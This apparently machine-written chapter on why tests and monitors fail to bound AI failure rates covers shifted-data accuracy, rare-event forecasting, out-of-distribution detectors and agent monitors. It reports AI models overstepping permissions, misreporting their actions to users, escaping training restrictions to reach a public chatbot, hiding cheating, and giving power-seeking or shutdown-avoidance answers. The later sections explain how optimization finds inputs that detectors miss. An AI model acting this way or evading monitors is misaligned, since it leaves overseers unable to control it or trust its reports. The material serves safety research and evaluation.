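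Part of the difficulty is that each remaining fault rarely causes an error. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users can ignore such a fault, but someone searching for it could still find it.

Engineers in other fields can avoid this problem by testing beyond normal conditions. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will probably hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events and nobody can say which inputs are heavier than others.

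### Accuracy on shifted data

In practice, a test record often predicts much more than it can guarantee. Arbital concedes that draws from one barrel can tell us something about a similar one, and researchers have measured how much for image recognition.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on new images from its training source and on images from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies (50 percent becomes 0 and 97.7 percent becomes 2). On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

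| Training images | Shifted test images | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of ten kinds of object | A newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A newly collected version, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
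| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |

The line usually lies below equal accuracy, so models do worse on the shifted images, but by a predictable amount. A model that does better than another on the old images usually does better on the new ones too. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues mention concurrent work that found similar lines in object detection, natural language processing and magnetic resonance imaging.

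They offer a simple theory of why this happens. In it, each image is a point in d-dimensional space, and the two classes form round clouds with spread σ around the points μ and −μ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier, the probit of the new accuracy is close to α/γ times the probit of the old one, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95 percent accuracy falls to about 88 percent, and one with 99 percent falls to about 95 percent.

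The random direction hardly matters, because in a space of 100,000 dimensions it is almost perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses. An adversary who knows the classifier can instead choose the direction that reduces accuracy most. If β is 0.5 and σ is 1, this worst direction takes the model with 95 percent accuracy down to 74 percent, while a random one leaves it at about 88. Miller and colleagues note that when the direction is chosen this way, the relationship between old and new accuracy can stop being linear.

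The line also has exceptions that involve no adversary. Models that detected tumors in tissue images with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the linear relationship (R² = 0.44), but noise that varied in the same pattern as the images mostly preserved it (R² = 0.93). Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, can make the correlation negative. Developers who picked the model with the best test accuracy would then tend to get one that does worse after the shift.

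Developers shouldn't assume that models' accuracy under a new kind of shift will fall on a line when plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data, but they can check. If they have results for a few dozen older models on both kinds of data, they can see whether the line exists and, if it does, use it to predict the next model's accuracy under the shift. The line predicts average accuracy, so a model can lie exactly on it while its rare errors become much more harmful.

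### Forecasting rare failures

Rare errors need a different method. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, presents a method with four steps. It is based on the observation that a query that got a safe answer may still have had some chance of getting a dangerous one. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, p.

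1. Estimate p for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

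The straight line in step 3 follows from an assumption about the tail. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the distribution of a random quantity's extremes approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a probability p of 1 in 3,000 of producing a harmful answer, and −ln p for the worst query halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a 1.8 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 a 13.5 percent chance. Answering each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but answering 100,000 queries in use would have roughly an even chance of producing at least one.

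To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would do. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

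The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of how often queries would cross a given danger level had a smaller average error, about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the simpler method.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different kinds of assistants, such as sales or medical assistants, and forecast how many would lead the model to choose an answer that increased its own power or kept it from being shut down. The forecasts were off by about a factor of ten on average. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may be a poor guide to how it acts on real tasks.

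*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method to estimate each query's risk and the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a risk threshold. If one query in 10,000 does, the chance is about 39 percent for 5,000 queries. The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, or 7,725 queries in total, with 30 percent for estimation and 70 percent to represent queries in actual use. If paraphrases of the same question ended up in both parts, forecasting was easier than it would be with truly new questions.

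Both methods use test results to predict what will happen over many more cases of the same kind. They cover a user who tries 100,000 queries from the tested distribution and keeps the worst result, which is a form of best-of-n, but not one who studies each refusal and rewrites the next query. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study distribution shifts and that real adversaries may adapt. Their forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while popular systems answer billions of queries. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody can easily check whether the tail keeps its shape.

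### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of its actions. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

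The model had become less prone to what Mint calls "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized action. That fits the argument about training pressure, since a model that learns to finish hard tasks may also learn to finish them in ways nobody approved. However, OpenAI has not said what caused the behavior.

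Tests could catch this problem because of conditions that don't always hold. If the tendency came from training, the selection was over before the tests began, so the testers were sampling the system as it would be in use. The behavior must also have been common enough to appear in a limited number of trials, and the testers were looking for it. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because one failure proves that the system can fail, and no number of passed tests can rule that out.

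Tests before release come too late for anything a model does during training. On September 20, a different OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

### Claims that survive selection

When selection is weak, a test record without failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate in use. If people take the first answer or choose among a few, and their requests are of the kinds the testers sampled, the failure rate is at most the upper bound from testing times the number of candidate answers. When the requests change for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, this bound is no longer reliable, but a comparison between two models often still is. Tail forecasts can extrapolate from the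 test results to perhaps a thousand times as many cases, with errors that are often within a factor of ten but sometimes far larger.

A system's past success no longer limits its failure rate after strong selection, such as choosing among thousands of candidates or training that moves a policy by many nats. It still shows that the system can do the task. To estimate the failure rate, developers have to test the selected outputs or the retrained model, and test again whenever the selection gets stronger.

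An adversary needs only one failure that can be repeated, however rare failures are in general. KataGo's long record against human players accurately predicted its next game against an ordinary opponent, but not a game against one trained to beat it. For opponents like that, the only relevant evidence comes from people who have tried to make the system fail. If they find no failures, that result covers only the kind and amount of searching they did. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

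## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and states

A clean test record is weak evidence of how a system will handle cases unlike the tested ones, so developers would like the system to detect such cases and act more carefully. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to do this.

1. Developers choose a score that measures how unlike the training data a case is.
2. They calculate the score for familiar cases that they kept out of training, and they set a threshold. If they set it at the 95th percentile, 5 percent of familiar cases will score above it.
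3. In use, the system calculates the score for each new case. If the score is above the threshold, the system stops, asks a person or switches to a more cautious policy.

The warehouse cart described earlier had never turned faster than 2 meters per second. A detector that flagged a planned turn at 6 meters per second could make the cart fall back to 2.

Researchers usually rate an unfamiliarity score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

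### Scores taken from a trained network

The simplest score is a classifier's own confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer. A classifier gives each possible answer a number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the highest probability was often lower for unfamiliar cases. The AUROC was 95 percent for separating photos of scenes from the small object photos of CIFAR-10. It was only 61 percent for separating weblog text from the newspaper text they had trained a grammar tagger on, and the tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 93 percent. A classifier trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 percent.

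Softmax also discards information. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 99.99 percent, and so do logits of 5, −5 and −5, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score keeps the difference. It is

−ln(sum of e^logit over all the answers),

which is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second. Training pushes up the logit of the right answer, so energy tends to be lower for cases like the training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the example of a CIFAR-10 photo and a photo of a house number, which received confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They set thresholds that raised false alarms on 5 percent of CIFAR-10 photos, then tried six other sets of images. On average, confidence missed 51 percent of the unfamiliar images and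 energy missed 33 percent. After further training on a large collection of other images as examples of the unfamiliar, the energy score missed only 3 percent, but developers can't collect examples of problems they haven't imagined.

Another approach measures how far a new case is from the classes a network was trained on. The network represents each case as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called features. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how developers record the average features of each class and how the features vary around that average. The Mahalanobis distance from a new case to a class counts each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 gives a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution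 Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that this distance worked better than ordinary distance or confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-10. This method can't detect a difference that the features don't represent.

Developers can also train the same network several times from different random starting points and use the disagreement between the copies as the score. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), networks trained on handwritten digits and then shown letters agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked less like digits. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a case with the training data. Copies that learned the same wrong pattern will agree.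 Five networks trained on the cloudy tank photos would probably all classify a tank in sunshine as an empty forest with high confidence.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Flagging images that a generative model rates as improbable can fail completely to detect unfamiliar ones, although it seems to be the most direct method. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, and it gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photos, including those it had trained on. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each of an image's 3,072 numbers, so lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothes also gave handwritten digits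 a higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way, although a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photos a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the mean and variance of the two sets of images and the shape of the model's distribution. For example, suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers independently follows a standard normal distribution. The most likely image has every number at zero, and its density is about e^1536 times that of a typical image. But typical images lie about 55 units from that point, and almost none lie close to it. An image whose numbers vary less than those of the training images is nearer the center, so it gets a higher likelihood even though the model would almost never produce it.

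One repair uses the ratio of two models' likelihoods. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several versions on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Making the house numbers 1.8 times as bright lowered one version's AUROC from 95 percent to 31 percent, which is worse than guessing.

### Which cases are detectable

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard set of tests, separates "near" cases, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones. Detection performance often differs greatly between the two, and the gap remains for the recent method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on both images and text.

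| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's categories | Near | 84.2% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 99.97% |

There is a theoretical reason to expect no universal detector. Fang, Li and colleagues study a learner trained only on familiar cases in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and the longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner's error approaches the lowest error that any detector of its type could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every kind of unfamiliar case under consideration.

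Learning the best detector from familiar cases alone is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap freely. Suppose familiar cases are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2, and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 1 to 3. The best detector accepts numbers between 1 and 2 if familiar cases are more common, and rejects them if unfamiliar cases are more common. The training data contain no unfamiliar cases, so a detector can't learn from them which kind is more common. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap if the detectors have limited complexity. Some arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar cases are then too intricate for any of these detectors to separate, and the best compromise again depends on how common the unfamiliar cases are.

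They also show that, for a finite number of possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly if, for each distribution, one detector can be close to the best on familiar cases and on every kind of unfamiliar case at once. Images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data fit this condition. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection works much better in practice than these results suggest. They use a looser definition of learnability, which doesn't require a single convergence rate for all problems, and show that several of the impossible cases then become learnable.

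### Base rates

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, uses the standard formula for the share of alarms that are real:

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of cases that are truly unfamiliar, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false alarm rate. Suppose 100 cases in a million are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 percent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It raises about 50,000 alarms, of which 95 are real.

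A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar cases. The table assumes that the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The detector's AUROC is then 99 percent, which is higher than most of the results above.

| False alarm rate | Unfamiliar cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms in a million cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
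| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 100 | 25% |

How much these false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it makes the cart take a corner slowly, 50,000 unnecessary slow corners in a million do little harm. If a person has to spend a minute on each alarm, finding the 95 real cases takes about 835 hours. People also lose focus. According to *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who used an alert-based system grew tired and missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

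Repeated checks add further false alarms. A daily check with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested detectors that compare each day's data with a reference. With fewer than 200 cases a day, one detector raised false alarms on nearly all 30 days. Making each check stricter to account for the number of checks reduced false alarms, but the detectors missed more real changes.

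### Language models and agents

Likelihood is a natural score for detecting unfamiliar text because language models already calculate it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes using the ratio of a model's likelihoods before and after training on a particular kind of text. Easily predicted text gets a high likelihood both times, so the ratio removes some of the bias toward simple inputs seen in Glow.

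*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested whether novelty scores help catch unfamiliar kinds of harmful behavior. The researchers started with a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a system has behaved badly, and added two novelty scores, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) and feature distance. The table shows the average share of bad cases each monitor caught.

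| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Several guard models | 34.0% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard model and feature distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Guard model and both scores | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

The novelty scores helped at every false alarm rate, but at a rate of 1 percent even the best monitor missed more than half of the bad cases. Using several guard models gave almost no benefit, perhaps because they made the same mistakes.

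Low base rates are a serious problem for agent monitors too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that attackers had taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 88 percent, but when 2 percent of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 percent, only one alert in 250 would be real. The share of real alerts also depended on the harmless runs. At the 2 percent rate, it was 11.7 percent if they were all ordinary and 3.9 percent if they were all hard to tell from attacks.

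Published results can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97 to 99 percent of its detectors' flags were correct, but explains that 144 of the 165 runs in the test had failed. On that test, about 98 percent of flags would be correct for a detector that flags 60 percent of failed runs and 10 percent of successful ones. If only one run in 100 failed, about 6 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

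In long runs, it is hard to decide what should count as unfamiliar. An agent that chooses among ten ordinary actions at each of 50 steps will almost always produce a new sequence, so a detector that flags new sequences would flag almost every run. A detector that checks each step separately might miss an agent that copied a customer list, opened a network connection and sent the file to a stranger, because each of those steps is ordinary.

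*Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged the features of all the steps in a run and looked for runs with unusual averages. This worked poorly because one odd step hardly changes the average of a long run. Comparing the run with the user's task worked better, but the method was unreliable on runs recorded in a different format. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking a run periodically, stopping it before the next step if something looks wrong, and returning the agent to the step where the error occurred.

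Checking more often also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe output. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 percent at each step and the steps are independent, the monitor will stop 63 percent of safe runs of 1,000 steps. To stop only 5 percent, its false alarm rate per step has to be about 0.005 percent.

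Judging individual steps also gets harder as runs get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of agents' steps and found that their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs, though one model that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a measurable warning sign in coding agents' runs before they fail. But it reports that agents running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes fell into loops from which they rarely recovered, with no clear link to how full their memory was. A monitor that tracked only the length of the record would miss these loops.

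Training can cause a similar drift. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, argue that common training methods correct for differences between policies at each token or over a whole answer, but ignore how small differences add up and lead to very different states. Correcting for this made training more stable and improved results on some mathematics tests by up to 48 percent over a standard method. The correction adjusts what the model learns from each state, but it doesn't flag unfamiliar states when a run reaches them.

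### When optimization acts on the detector

When a system generates many candidates and keeps only those that pass the detector, unfamiliar cases no longer arrive just by chance, because the search also selects for the detector's mistakes. Suppose each bad candidate independently has a 5 percent chance of passing. Among 100 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 percent. If bad candidates score higher than good ones, the system will then choose a bad one that passed.

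The detector still helps. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is bad and that bad candidates always score highest. Without a detector, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates is bad 63 percent of the time. If the detector catches 95 percent of bad candidates, only one candidate in 20,000 is both bad and able to pass, so the figure falls to about 5 percent. It returns to 63 percent when the system draws 20,000 candidates. The detector therefore offsets a twentyfold increase in the number of candidates, or about 3 nats of optimization pressure.

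Independence across candidates is a middle case between two extremes. If the detector catches every version of a trick, trying more candidates won't get one past it. If it misses every version, the first one passes. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances, for example, would have given almost no warning of the adversary's trick.

A search that can read the detector's score needs fewer attempts to find an input the detector misses, because it can adjust a candidate gradually until the score falls below the threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues cite many studies showing that it is easy to find or construct inputs on which a network is confident and wrong. An agent trained to avoid alarms may learn to stay in familiar situations, or it may learn which unfamiliar ones the detector misses, much as o3-mini learned to hide its cheating.

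Even if developers keep the detector out of training and use it only for monitoring, they can still end up selecting models that evade it. Suppose they retrain a model whenever it sets off an alarm and release the first version that doesn't. If every version has the same fault and a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. Investigating the cause of each alarm is safer.

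### Penalizing novelty

Developers can penalize novelty during the search instead of filtering candidates afterwards. They subtract a penalty from the score of unfamiliar options, so that familiar ones rank higher. Conservative methods in offline reinforcement learning do this by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the recorded data. The prior in protein design and the penalty on unusual answers in language-model training work on the same principle.

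The cart example shows the penalty's drawback. A quarter turn with a radius of 2 meters is about 3.1 meters long, so it takes 1.6 seconds at 2 meters per second. Suppose the planner adds a penalty for each meter per second above 2 and minimizes the total.

- With a penalty below about 0.31 seconds, it chooses a speed above 3.2 meters per second, and the cart skids.
- Between 0.31 and 0.79 seconds, it chooses a speed that is faster than any in the record and still safe.
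- Above 0.79 seconds, it never goes faster than 2 meters per second, so it gains nothing from planning.

The record contains no skids, so it can't tell the developers which penalties are in the useful range.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a guarantee for an idealized agent that doesn't need a measure of novelty. The agent weights every model of the world it considers possible and updates the weights as it learns. It uses only the highest-weighted models that together make up a share β of the total weight. It judges each policy by the lowest value that any of these models predicts for it, and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. It asks a human mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy's lowest value is zero.

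Like Cohen's later theorem about KL limits, the argument relies on a twin that matches the original until some unprecedented event, such as an explosion at the plant. Here the twin is a copy of the true world model, except that it predicts zero reward forever after the event. If β is high enough, the twin is among the models the agent consults. The worst-case value of causing the event is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

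The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's starting weight. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad. But if w is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999 percent to guarantee a chance of at most 1 percent, and a β of 95 percent guarantees nothing. Events that take longer to describe tend to have twins with smaller weights, so the guarantee is usually weaker for them.

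The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, but heads earns twice as much, and in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls toward zero. They don't say how long this takes, and nobody can compute the agent for realistic problems. They also mention an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

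The guarantee applies equally to good events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid causing the first cure for a disease as well as the first explosion, because both are unprecedented. A person would have to take the first step each time, but people often want a capable system because nobody knows what that step is.
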